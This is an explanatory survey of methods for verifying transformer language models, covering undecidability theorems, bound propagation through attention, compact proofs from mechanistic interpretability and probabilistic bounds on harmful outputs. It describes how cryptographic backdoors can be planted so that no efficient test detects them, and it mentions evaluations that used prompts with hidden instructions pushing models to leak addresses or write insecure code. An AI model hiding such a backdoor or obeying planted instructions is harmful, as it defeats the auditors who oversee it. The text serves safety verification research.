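No algorithm can calculate a maximum length for the shortest text a transformer accepts, because whether it accepts any text at all is undecidable. If an algorithm could calculate that length, it could settle the question by trying every text up to it.

Long counterexamples may still have short descriptions, such as "a million *a*'s". *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies the C-RASP programs that can only count up to fixed limits. Together, these programs recognize the same languages as transformers with rounding everywhere. The paper proves that if such a program accepts anything, it accepts some text whose compressed form is only polynomially long. It also proves that the basic question is NP-complete for these programs, so a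 NO always has short evidence that a checker can confirm quickly. This doesn't yet give short evidence for transformers themselves, because the known translation can make the program exponentially larger than the transformer.

### Models that write intermediate steps

A language model also reads the tokens it has written, which can make it much more powerful. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, a theoretical computer whose memory is a tape with a head moving along it. At every step, the transformer writes a token that records which symbol the machine wrote and which way the head moved. To find the symbol now under the head, it takes three steps:

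1. It adds up all the moves so far to get the head's position.
2. It finds the most recent step at which the head was there.
3. It reads off the symbol that the machine wrote at that step.

The number of intermediate tokens then works much like running time. With average-hard attention and precision that grows with the logarithm of the text's length, transformers that write polynomially many tokens solve exactly the problems that ordinary programs solve in polynomial time. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that if *r* is at least the length of the input, raising the limit from *r* tokens to *r*^1.01 lets transformers solve problems they could not solve before.

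Softmax transformers can simulate any Turing machine if the number of tokens is unlimited and their precision keeps growing. It is then undecidable whether a transformer ever writes a given token, even if the prompt is fixed and known, because this is Turing's problem of whether a machine ever prints a given symbol.

Fixed precision can remove this power. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, examined models that use floating-point numbers and no positional encodings. If such a model never stops writing, its output eventually repeats the same short sequence forever, and no token appears twice within that sequence. This let the researchers replace the step-by-step writing with a fixed set of logical formulas. But these models ignore the order of the input, and while they can recognize that it contains exactly five *a*'s, they can't recognize that it contains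 more *a*'s than *b*'s.

Commercial models stop at a length limit, so what one writes in response to a single prompt can be determined by running the model. For a claim about all prompts that fit in the context window, a counterexample is a transcript that also fits, and the checker replays it as before.

### From "undecidable" to "impossible to verify"

One can turn these theorems into an argument that nobody will ever verify a language model:

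1. For some classes of transformer, no algorithm can answer the basic question in every case.
2. Today's language models belong to those classes.
3. If no algorithm works for a whole class, nobody can verify any particular member of it.

The first premise is proved, but the second is false. The undecidability proofs rely on texts of unlimited length and numbers whose precision keeps growing, while real models have a finite context window and fixed precision. Either limit alone makes the question decidable.

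The third premise is also false. Termination is undecidable in general, but we can still prove that Euclid's algorithm terminates. Similarly, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange say that their theorem rules out methods that are fully automatic, sound and complete, which leaves room for methods that sometimes answer UNKNOWN.

The objection that verification takes too much computation is harder to answer. Verification is decidable by trying every text that fits in the context window, but there are far too many to try in practice. Complexity theory offers no general method that is guaranteed to be much faster.

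But these are also worst-case results. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete too, yet the best verifier settled most of the queries in the 2026 competition. The hardest transformers in the proofs contain a carefully built counter with an enormous range, and there is little reason to expect ordinary training to produce one. In the experiments that Yang and colleagues discuss, transformers trained on short texts may work on texts several times as long, but they always get worse at some length. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformer that cannot encode large counters and might therefore be easier to verify.

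None of this shows that trained models are easy to verify. A network that counts badly may have no short invariant that explains what it does, and the transformers in that competition were tiny compared with language models. The worst-case theorems leave open how hard it is to verify a typical trained model.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

A result from cryptography concerns trained models more directly. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider a bank that pays another company to train a network to judge loan applications. The company wants to keep a secret way to get any application approved.

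In their first construction, the company adds a part that checks *digital signatures*, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If the least significant digits of an application contain a valid signature, the network changes its decision. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the honest network. A tester who found an input on which the two networks differ would have forged a signature. If secure signature schemes exist, as most cryptographers believe, no efficient tester can find one. The construction only defeats people who test the network from outside, since someone who reads the weights might notice the signature checker.

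Their second construction is hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to *random Fourier features*, a method that draws the weights of the first layer at random and trains only the rest. The company draws these first-layer weights from a distribution with a hidden structure that looks random to anyone without the key. Telling this distribution from the usual one would mean solving *continuous learning with errors*, which cryptographers think is hard because it is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions.

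The backdoored network can look the same as one that is robust to small changes, even though every input has a small change that flips the network's decision. A fast, sound verifier of robustness must never answer YES for a backdoored network. If it answered YES for a noticeable share of the honest networks, its answers would distinguish the two kinds, which the assumption rules out. So it can answer YES for almost none of the honest networks, even though they are robust.

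The result covers only efficient algorithms, so a verifier that takes exponential time could still find the backdoor. The second construction is for a simple kind of network, and it doesn't show that a language model trained in the usual way can hide a backdoor from someone who reads its weights. The construction also assumes that the verifier gets a finished network from a supplier who chose the random numbers in private. If the numbers came from a public source that the supplier could not influence, the supplier could not hide this particular backdoor.

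### Verifying programs that stand in for transformers

If finished networks are so hard to check, one alternative is to learn something that verifiers can handle from the start. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, do this with C-RASP. They describe their method as the first automatic one for verifying C-RASP programs. One example program accepts a text of square brackets if every bracket has a partner:

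```
opens  = number of "[" so far
closes = number of "]" so far
bad    = closes > opens
accept = bad has never been true, and opens = closes
```

Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems in which variables change step by step. Each count becomes a variable that goes up by 1 whenever its condition holds. The result is like the counter from the beginning, except that each step reads one symbol and the counts have no upper limit. Kind 2, a model checker for Lustre, uses satisfiability solvers that can do arithmetic to look for a violation or a proof that none exists.

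Jiang and colleagues mainly check properties that compare two programs. Suppose a second program accepts any text with equally many opening and closing brackets. If the property is that the second program accepts every text the first accepts, the answer is YES. For the reverse property the answer is NO, and "][" is a counterexample because only the second program accepts it. When Kind 2 finds a violation, it returns a trace of inputs, which Jiang and colleagues convert back into a text that anyone can run through both programs.

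They used these checks in two experiments on 18 formal languages, such as balanced brackets and texts with more *a*'s than *b*'s. In the first, they used random search to look for a simpler program equivalent to a given one. Kind 2 checked each candidate, and every counterexample became a new example for the search. The method succeeded for 15 of the 18 languages within 300 seconds. Verification took 10 to 91 seconds in total, or roughly 2 to 4 seconds per round.

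The second experiment learned programs from labelled examples, requiring them to accept only texts that a partial specification allows. It succeeded for 11 languages, and verification took 6 to 48 seconds per language. In this setting, a candidate that violates the specification never becomes the final program.

Verifying C-RASP programs is undecidable in general, so Kind 2 must fail on some of them, but it handled these quickly. That is good evidence against the third premise of the argument above, but much weaker evidence about language models, because the programs are tiny and recognize textbook patterns. C-RASP also doesn't capture everything that transformers learn well. In experiments by Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, transformers readily learned to check whether the square of the number of *a*'s is at least the number of *b*'s, which no C-RASP program can express.

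The larger gap is between the program and the network. Jiang and colleagues note that existing translations from transformers to C-RASP work only for idealized transformers, not trained ones. Their method therefore learns a new program from examples of the task, and a YES from Kind 2 applies only to that program.

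## Proofs about a transformer's weights

A proof about a trained transformer has to start from the transformer's weights. The worst-case theorems don't rule out short certificates for particular networks. One way to look for a certificate is to propagate bounds through the network layer by layer, as verifiers do for ReLU networks. Another is to work out how the network does its task and base the proof on that.

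### Multiplying two unknowns

An attention operation, or *head*, computes a *query*, a *key* and a *value* at every position of the text, each of which is a list of numbers. To score position B for position A, the head multiplies each number in A's query by the matching number in B's key and adds up the products. Its output at A is the average of the values, weighted by the softmax of A's scores. A layer usually has several heads side by side.

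A ReLU network only ever multiplies its variables by fixed weights. In attention, the query and the key both depend on the prompt, so the verifier has to bound a product of two variables. Suppose a query number *q* lies between *q*₁ and *q*₂, and a key number *k* between *k*₁ and *k*₂. Neither *q* − *q*₁ nor *k*₂ − *k* can be negative, so their product can't be either. Multiplying it out gives a linear upper bound:

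*q* · *k* ≤ *k*₂ · *q* + *q*₁ · *k* − *q*₁ · *k*₂.

The same argument with *q*₂ − *q* and *k* − *k*₁ gives a second one:

*q* · *k* ≤ *k*₁ · *q* + *q*₂ · *k* − *q*₂ · *k*₁.

If *q* and *k* both lie between −1 and 1, their product is at most 1 + *q* − *k* and also at most 1 − *q* + *k*. At *q* = 1 and *k* = −1, the product is −1. The first bound gives 3, which is 4 too high, while the second is exact. The smaller of the two bounds is never more than 1 too high.

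*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) always used the first of the two bounds. The smaller of the two is hard to use because it is not linear, and carrying both forward multiplies the number of bounds at every product. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) rewrites the smaller of two numbers *u* and *v* as *u* − ReLU(*u* − *v*), so the verifier can apply existing methods for bounding ReLUs. The result is a mixture of the two bounds, (1 − α)*u* + α*v*, with a separate α between 0 and 1 for each product. Every such α gives a sound bound, so an ordinary training algorithm can adjust them all until the proof succeeds.

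Liu and colleagues tried this on 1,400 queries about ten models that classify reviews as favourable or unfavourable. The task in each query was to find how far the embedding of one word could move without changing the classification. The new method did about as well as the old one on one-layer models. On six-layer models, it proved the classification stable over distances up to 3.6 times as large.

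### Softmax and the weighted average

Suppose a head attends to only two tokens, "cat" with a score between 2 and 3, and "dog" with a score between 0 and 1. The weight of "cat" is lowest when "cat" scores 2 and "dog" scores 1, which gives 1/(1 + exp(1 − 2)), or 0.73. It is highest when "cat" scores 3 and "dog" scores 0, which gives 1/(1 + exp(0 − 3)), or 0.95. The two weights sum to 1, so the weight of "dog" lies between 0.05 and 0.27.

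Let the value of "cat" be 10 and that of "dog" 8. A verifier that treats the two weights as unrelated will combine 0.95 with 0.27 and compute an upper bound of 11.7 for the output, although no average of 10 and 8 can exceed 10. If it also requires the weights to add up to 1, the bound drops to 9.91. According to *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022), the second line of work on verifying transformers, from 2021, added this requirement to make the results more precise.

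The bound can still be loose if the score and the value depend on each other. Suppose the value of "cat" falls steadily from 10 to 9 as its score rises from 2 to 3. The bound of 9.91 combines a value of 10 with a score of 3, but no input produces both. The true maximum is 9.76. To find it, the verifier has to track scores and values together.

Much earlier work focused on the exponential function in softmax. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023), for example, derived better bounds for it and used existing methods for the products. But Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proved that attention is hard because of the products. Finding the exact worst case for a single head is NP-hard even with only two tokens, if both vary within boxes and one of them supplies the query. If the query is fixed, the exact worst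 case can be computed quickly.

The reason is a neat piece of algebra. The output is a sum of exp(score) × value over the tokens, divided by the sum of exp(score). So the output of the head in the example exceeds 9 exactly when

exp(score of "cat") × (value of "cat" − 9) + exp(score of "dog") × (value of "dog" − 9) > 0.

With a fixed query, each term depends on only one token, so the verifier can maximize the terms separately. Repeating this with thresholds other than 9 narrows down the exact maximum.

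The same method works for lists of permitted substitutions, such as ten words with five versions each. For a first-layer head whose query comes from the last word, the verifier can take each of that word's five versions and separately score the 45 versions of the other nine words against it. About 225 scores therefore cover all 9.8 million possible prompts. The method stops working in later layers, where every position contains information from earlier tokens and the terms are no longer independent.

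When the query varies over a continuous region, Ataei uses a relaxation that treats the products of attention weights and values as separate variables. On GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights that OpenAI released in 2019, the relaxation's bounds were tighter than ordinary linear bounds for every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty. As evidence for each bound, the solver returns a list of multipliers, much like those from Farkas' lemma. Putting any valid list into a fixed formula gives a true bound. A preliminary run on artificial heads without this step produced bounds that were too low in 230 of 60,154 cases, because the solver stops at an approximate solution.

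This certificate is short, but it covers only a very small part of the model. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and computing one such bound for a head with 13 tokens to attend to took a median of 382 seconds.

### Why the slack grows with depth

The bounds on one layer's output become the ranges for the next layer's queries and keys. The error in the first bound on a product is (*q* − *q*₁)(*k*₂ − *k*), so if both ranges are three times too wide, the error can be nine times as large. The layer after that then starts from even wider ranges. Bounding each operation separately also means assuming that all of them reach their worst case on the same input, which may be impossible.

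Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how quickly this happens in GPT-2 small. They let every number in the embeddings change by up to 0.001 and asked whether the token with the most attention stays the same. The table shows how often each method answered YES:

| Method | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds | 43.5% | 0.2% |
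| Interval bounds | 52.3% | 26.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Share of cases where an attack found no change | 72.7% | 78.1% |

The best method proves nearly everything that could be true about the first layer, but linear bounds prove almost nothing about the second, partly because of how they handle softmax in a network this wide.

Zhang and colleagues avoid some of the accumulation by replacing all the earlier layers with a single linear approximation around the actual input, plus an allowance for its error, instead of going through the layers one at a time. This let them check all of GPT-2 small, which they believe nobody had done before. When the embeddings changed by up to 0.002, the most probable next token stayed ahead of the other 19 leading candidates for 45 of 50 inputs. It stayed ahead of every other token in the vocabulary of about 50,000 for 20 of the 50. They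 also tried GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights, but only on the attention in its second layer, which took about 45 minutes per input.

These results fall short of proof because, beyond the first layer, the allowance for error is estimated from sampled points and multiplied by a safety factor, which was 2 for the whole of GPT-2 small. A proved formula for the allowance exists, but the reported results use the tighter estimate. An attack found no violation in 450 tests, which is reassuring but does not prove that none exists. A sound verifier would therefore have to return UNKNOWN.

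The region is also tiny. A change of 0.002 is at most about 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so a YES covers no text other than the original input. The first verifiers for transformers, in 2020 and 2021, handled sentiment classifiers. Five years later the models are larger, but the typical query is still about small changes to the embeddings of one input.

### A transformer that finds the largest number

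None of these methods uses knowledge of what the network has learned. *Mechanistic interpretability* research tries to supply this knowledge by reverse-engineering a trained network into steps that people can follow. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used it to shorten proofs.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has one layer with a single attention head and no ReLU network. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and the models answered 99.92% of them correctly on average.

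Each proof gives a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all possible inputs, not just those near one input. It has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument, valid for any weights, that a certain calculation never gives more than the true accuracy. The second is a record of that calculation for one model. The record is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the record.

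The simplest proof runs the model on every input. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations. This proof was feasible only for inputs of up to four numbers.

To do better, they looked at what the models had learned. The head gives larger numbers more attention, with each number getting about 3.4 times as much as the number one below it would. If the largest two numbers are 63 and 62 and the others are small, 63 gets about 77% of the attention and 62 gets most of the rest. The head then copies what it attends to, so 63 gets the highest score. The order of the four numbers hardly matters, and neither does the *direct path*, by which the last number affects the output without going through attention.

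The first shortcut uses the same algebra as the threshold trick above. For a wrong answer to beat the right one, a sum with one term per input number has to be positive. Take the input 50, 30, 7, 20, and write *T*(30) for the term that comes from 30. Leaving out the small effects of position, the sum is

*T*(50) + *T*(30) + *T*(7) + *T*(20).

For the input 50, 30, 30, 20, the sum is *T*(50) + 2*T*(30) + *T*(20), and for 50, 7, 7, 20 it is *T*(50) + 2*T*(7) + *T*(20). The sum for 50, 30, 7, 20 is the average of these two. If the model is right about both of the simpler inputs, their sums are negative, so the average is negative and the model is also right about 50, 30, 7, 20.

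The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It assumes the least favourable order to account for position. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power, and the calculation can reuse many intermediate results. This *cubic* proof takes about 34 million (2²⁵) operations and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. This is lower than the model's true accuracy because when a simple input fails, the proof also excludes every input that depends on it.

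Shorter proofs can't check every combination of three numbers, so they rely more on the mechanism. For example, numbers well below the largest get very little attention, so the proof can group them and use a worst-case bound on what the head copies from them. The table of attention scores has a row for each possible last number and a column for each number attended to, and all 64 rows are nearly the same. A single pattern therefore captures most of the table, and the proof only has to bound the rest.

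Bounding each part separately loses accuracy when the parts share a variable. Suppose one part contributes 10 or −10 depending on whether a number is odd or even, and another contributes the opposite, give or take 1. The total is never below −1, but adding the two separate minimums gives −10 − 11 = −21. Moving the second part's average for odd numbers and its average for even numbers into the first part fixes this. The first part is then always 0, the second is between −1 and 1, and the bound is −1 again. This works only if someone has noticed which quantities vary together.

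Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies in all: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 shorter ones. Here are some of them, with averages over the 151 models:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without moving averages | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a single pattern for the direct path | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
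| The same, with a cruder bound on what is left over | 2²¹ | 0.00034% |

The cubic proof is the most impressive of these, since it is about four million times shorter than brute force and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. Going from cubic to sub-cubic shortens the proof by only another factor of 16 here and lowers the proven accuracy by another 25 points. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, though, the cube of the vocabulary size is 10¹⁵ and the square is 10¹⁰, so a proof for a real language model would need to be sub-cubic.

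Shorter proofs generally needed more knowledge of the mechanism. Gross and colleagues measured this by counting the free numbers each proof leaves unexplained. The count fell from about 2³⁰ for brute force to 2¹⁴ for the cubic proof and 2¹² or 2¹³ for the rest. The explanation also has to be true of the model. Among proofs that replace the table of attention scores with a single pattern, the guarantees tended to be better for models whose tables were close to such a pattern.

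### Errors that nobody can explain

The proof in the last row of the table guarantees only about 57 correct answers out of 16.8 million, although the models are right almost every time. The gap comes from the method of proof, not from a flaw in the models or in the description of the mechanism. The proof has to assume that everything the description leaves out pushes the model toward a wrong answer, and a crude bound on the omitted parts makes their assumed effect so large that little can be guaranteed.

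The problem gets worse when a proof makes several approximations in sequence. The table of attention scores is the product of several matrices. Multiplying them out and then replacing the product with a single pattern causes only a small error. Simplifying each matrix first takes less computation, but the proof must then assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound is orders of magnitude above the actual error, so the guarantee is vacuous.

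If 10,000 errors each have size 1 and unknown sign, their total could be as large as 10,000, but with random signs it is typically about 100. To use the smaller figure, a proof needs a reason why the signs don't all agree. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short reason exists, because the errors are noise left over from training. This problem arose within a single layer, whereas a language model has dozens, each with a network of neurons that these small models lacked.

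Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the whole field depends on the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms by which networks generalize. A certificate requires a little less because nobody has to find it illuminating, as the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples showed. An AI system could therefore in principle find descriptions that people would not. But noise is hard for both people and AI systems to compress, and it remains even when the description of the mechanism is correct.

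### Networks that stand in for a layer

For larger models, researchers often observe a mechanism on individual inputs, and it may not hold if those inputs change slightly. Earlier work identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer that detect repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences with a repeated name, letting the embeddings change by up to 0.0005. They proved that the most-attended token stays the same in all 60 sentences for one head, but proved this in only one sentence for the other. The proofs don't rely on the sampled estimate because these heads are in the first layer.

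The networks of neurons between attention layers are harder to interpret, because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. To address this, researchers usually train an *interpretable replacement network*, a much wider network in which only a few neurons, called *features*, are active at a time. A *sparse autoencoder* learns to reproduce the list of numbers at some point in the model, and a *transcoder* learns to reproduce the output of one of the networks between attention layers. Another language model then labels each feature based on texts that activate it. GPT-2 has 768 numbers per position, and its replacement networks have 24,576 features.

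These labels describe the replacement, so they help an auditor only if the replacement behaves like the original. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this condition into a verification query. They run the original and the replacement on the same input, subtract one output from the other, and use a verifier to search for the smallest δ such that no number in the difference exceeds δ anywhere in a region. They define the region by replacing words in a sentence with synonyms, recording the model's internal numbers for each version, and taking the smallest box that contains them all.

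A certified δ is an upper bound on the worst error, and an attack that searches the box gives a lower bound. For the autoencoder near the start of GPT-2, the certified bound was typically below 1, which is about as much as the model's own numbers change between paraphrases. Both bounds rise in later layers, so the replacements get worse there, and a loose verifier can't be the only reason the certified bound rises. Autoencoders for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with up to 2.6 billion weights showed a similar pattern. Each sentence took about 1.4 minutes per layer on a laptop.

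When GPT-2's autoencoder for layer 6 was retrained with the verifier's bounds in the training objective, the certified δ fell by about 90%, but the interpretation was still unstable. A feature provably stays among the 20 most active if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value in the box. Only 2 or 3 of the original top 20 passed this test.

The replacement does not account for all of that figure. GPT-2's own next-token prediction changes in 21% of cases when a single word is swapped for a synonym, so one would expect some features to change too. The box also contains many points that no sentence produces. In the paper's opening example, a request to "culture a sample" activates biology features, and an attack pushes all of them out of the top eight. But the attack found a point inside the box, and an auditor would encounter that point only if an actual sentence produced it.

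Ladner and Althoff have not verified a whole model. They built each layer's box from recorded numbers instead of propagating the first box through the network, because the bounds become too loose after several layers. To verify the whole model, they propose checking one layer at a time that every output from its box lies inside the next layer's box.

Such a chain of boxes would work like an inductive invariant with one condition per layer, as long as the last box excludes the violation. It would also be short. For GPT-2 small, 12 boxes with two limits for each of 768 numbers come to 18,432 numbers per position. The boxes don't yet form a complete chain, because the one at layer 6 was about five times too small. Enlarging it makes the next layer's output harder to contain, so Ladner and Althoff suggest that developers may have to retrain the language model itself to make it verifiable. Even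 a complete chain would cover only paraphrases of one sentence.

### Presuming independence

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded the work on finding the largest number, has proposed using *heuristic arguments* instead of proofs for this purpose. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, describes these as arguments that estimate a quantity by assuming that two things are unrelated unless there is a known reason to think otherwise. For example, such an argument estimates the average of a product *XY* as the average of *X* times the average of *Y*. If someone later points out a connection between *X* and *Y*, the estimate is revised to account for it. Mathematicians often reason this way informally. The paper lists properties that a formal version should have, but leaves finding a fully satisfactory one as an open problem.

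A proof has to allow for the 10,000 errors of unknown sign adding up to 10,000. A heuristic argument can rest on the presumption that the signs are independent, in which case the probability that the total exceeds 500 is about three in ten million. This doesn't require explaining the noise. Gross and colleagues suggest typical-case guarantees of this kind as a possible way to deal with the errors that made their shortest proofs empty.

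The presumption can be false. If the 10,000 signs all depend on one hidden cause, the total can be 10,000 whenever that cause is present, and the estimate of three in ten million no longer holds. Someone planting a backdoor would aim for this, using weights that look like random noise until the trigger arrives. Training could also produce such a connection by accident, and users who search for harmful responses would have a reason to find it. A checker could confirm every calculation in the argument, but not that the argument accounted for every important connection.

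## Bounds on the probability of a bad response

The bounds in the previous section are loose because computing them means tracking a whole region of inputs through the network. A fixed prompt is a single input, so anyone with the weights can run the network on it and get the exact probability of every possible next token, apart from rounding error. The only remaining uncertainty is which tokens the sampler will pick.

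Plain sampling can produce almost any response, so it is more useful to ask how probable a bad response is than whether one can occur.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models. Under *greedy decoding* (temperature 0), Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74%. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%. Even very rare harmful responses matter at scale, since a service that receives a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, will produce about one a day.

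### Generation as a Markov chain

A *Markov chain* is a system that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A language model answering a prompt is a Markov chain whose state is the text so far. Each step adds a token to the response, so no state repeats and the chain forms a tree. The root is the empty response, and each path ends at the end marker or the length limit.

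The probability of a complete response is the product of the token probabilities along its path. The probability of a bad response is the sum of these products over all responses that violate the property, but the tree is far too large to compute this sum exactly.

A few tokens usually have most of the probability, so LLMChecker, a tool that Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) present in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, considers only the most probable tokens at each step. It keeps tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold α, but never more than *k* tokens. All the other tokens lead to an extra state where the text stops. Storm, an existing probabilistic model checker, then analyses the resulting chain.

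One test prompted models with the opening of a famous novel, "Lolita, light of my life," and measured how closely the next five tokens matched the original. Gemma-7B produced a near copy with probability 0.33 and Gemma-2B with probability 0.06. Calculating such probabilities can take a lot of computation, even for five tokens. For the prompt "The player won because", with α = 0.8 and *k* = 15, the chain for Mistral-7B had about 255,000 states, and the tool took more than 13 hours to find that a male-gendered continuation had probability 0.0365.

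This figure is exact for the reduced chain, but only a lower bound for the model. Each step may discard up to 20% of the probability, so five steps may discard up to 67%, or more if the limit of *k* tokens applies first. LLMChecker doesn't count male-gendered text on the discarded branches, so a result of 0 means only that no such text occurred on the branches it kept.

### How BEAVER works

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, keep account of everything they leave out, which gives them a bound on each side. Their verifier starts with one unresolved branch, the empty response, and repeats these steps:

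1. Take the most probable unresolved branch.
2. If it is a complete response, run the oracle on it and record whether it satisfies the property.
3. Otherwise run the network on it once, and replace it with its continuations, one for each possible next token.

The probability that a response satisfies the property is at least the total probability of the responses accepted so far, and at most 1 minus the total probability of those rejected so far. BEAVER stops when no unresolved branch has a probability above a chosen *tolerance*, or when it reaches its limit on network runs.

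Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.70, B with probability 0.25, or C with probability 0.05. After A, the response ends immediately with probability 0.9, and the response "A" satisfies the property. After B, the response ends immediately with probability 0.8, and the response "B" violates the property.

| Step | Branch | Probability | What BEAVER does | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty response | 1 | Runs the network: A, B or C | 0 to 1 |
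| 2 | A, unfinished | 0.70 | Runs the network: ends (0.63) or goes on (0.07) | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | "A", complete | 0.63 | Runs the oracle: satisfies | 0.63 to 1 |
| 4 | B, unfinished | 0.25 | Runs the network: ends (0.20) or goes on (0.05) | 0.63 to 1 |
| 5 | "B", complete | 0.20 | Runs the oracle: violates | 0.63 to 0.80 |

The probability of satisfying the property therefore lies between 0.63 and 0.80. The gap of 0.17 is the total probability of the responses that are still unresolved: longer responses that start with A (0.07) or B (0.05), and all responses that start with C (0.05). Counting all of these as violations gives the lower bound, and counting none of them gives the upper bound.

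With a tolerance of 0.07, BEAVER would stop here. The tolerance limits each unresolved branch separately, so many small branches can add up to a gap much larger than the tolerance.

A continuation is never more probable than the text it continues. A verifier that takes the most probable branch first therefore runs the network only on partial responses whose probability exceeds the tolerance. Any other verifier that builds the tree one branch at a time must also run the network on all of these, so none can reach the same tolerance with fewer runs. Drawing responses at random is less efficient because in the example 63% of the draws would produce "A" again, and repeats don't tighten the bounds.

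When checking a safety property, BEAVER can reject an unfinished response and all its continuations as soon as the response contains a violation. In an example from Wadhwa and colleagues, a model writes shell commands and must not use certain dangerous ones. Rejecting early avoids three of the eight network runs and lowers the upper bound from 0.91 to 0.83. An earlier version, *Beaver*, handled only safety properties. The November 2026 version accepts any deterministic oracle that reads the complete response.

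Keeping a continuation for every token in the vocabulary at every step would take too much memory, so BEAVER also discards improbable tokens. Unlike LLMChecker, it adds their probability to the upper bound, as if every discarded branch satisfied the property. The bounds therefore hold for the model's full distribution.

### Lists of responses as evidence

In the example, the response "B" violates the property and has probability 0.20, which refutes the claim that the model satisfies the property with probability at least 0.9. In general, the counterexample is a set of violating responses whose total probability exceeds the allowed limit, like the sets of runs that refute a bound on the probability that a machine breaks down.

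The certificate has the same form. If the claim is that the model satisfies the property with probability at least 0.6, the response "A" alone proves it, because "A" satisfies the property and has probability 0.63. Evidence for a YES and evidence for a NO therefore differ much less than usual. In both cases the checker confirms that the listed responses are complete and all different, recalculates their probabilities, runs the oracle on each and adds up the total. It doesn't need the tree or the order of the search.

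The checker has to run the language model and reproduce its probabilities, which vary slightly on an ordinary server because of rounding. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated a run with identical settings, 3 to 6 of 300 prompts changed category. A claim should therefore leave some margin between the total and the threshold.

The proof can also be very long. To prove that a bad response has probability at most one in a million, the good responses listed must have a total probability of at least 0.999999. If the model can word a good answer in thousands of ways, the list has to contain nearly all of them. A counterexample could be a single bad response with probability 0.000002, although someone would have to find it.

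### What BEAVER found

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion weights on three tasks, with 300 prompts per task. Each prompt combined a request with hidden instructions that pressed the model to comply. Depending on the task, the oracle checked the response for any of 3,294 email addresses from leaked Enron correspondence, for insecure patterns in C and C++ code, or for text that a classifier called Detoxify scores as toxic. Responses were limited to 16 tokens for the email task and 32 for the other two.

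They called a prompt *risky* if BEAVER proved that the model satisfies the property with probability below 0.9, *safe* if it proved a probability of at least 0.9, and *open* if the bounds left both possible. The table gives the numbers of risky, safe and open prompts in that order:

| Model | Leaked addresses | Insecure code | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
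| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

On toxicity, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a verifier that drew random responses, and used less than a quarter as many network runs. On code, it proved only 1.2 times as many risky. The two verifiers reached nearly the same verdicts on the addresses, because a few short responses have most of the probability, but random drawing needed 13 times as many runs. Working on 32 prompts at a time, BEAVER finished all 300 prompts of a task in under 25 minutes on one graphics processor, or two for the largest model.

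A prompt classed as "safe" here may still produce a bad response one time in ten. On the code and toxicity tasks, the tokens that BEAVER discarded with these settings had a total probability of about 0.02 on average, so for a typical prompt it couldn't have proved that the probability of a good response was at least 0.999, even if every response it examined was good.

About 46% of the code prompts and 21% of the toxicity prompts stayed open. One reason is that a model can phrase the same refusal in many ways, each with a probability below the tolerance. More computation reduces the number of open prompts, but slowly. For Qwen3-4B on code, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduced the number from 176 to 99 and raised the average number of network runs per prompt from about 220 to 6,100.

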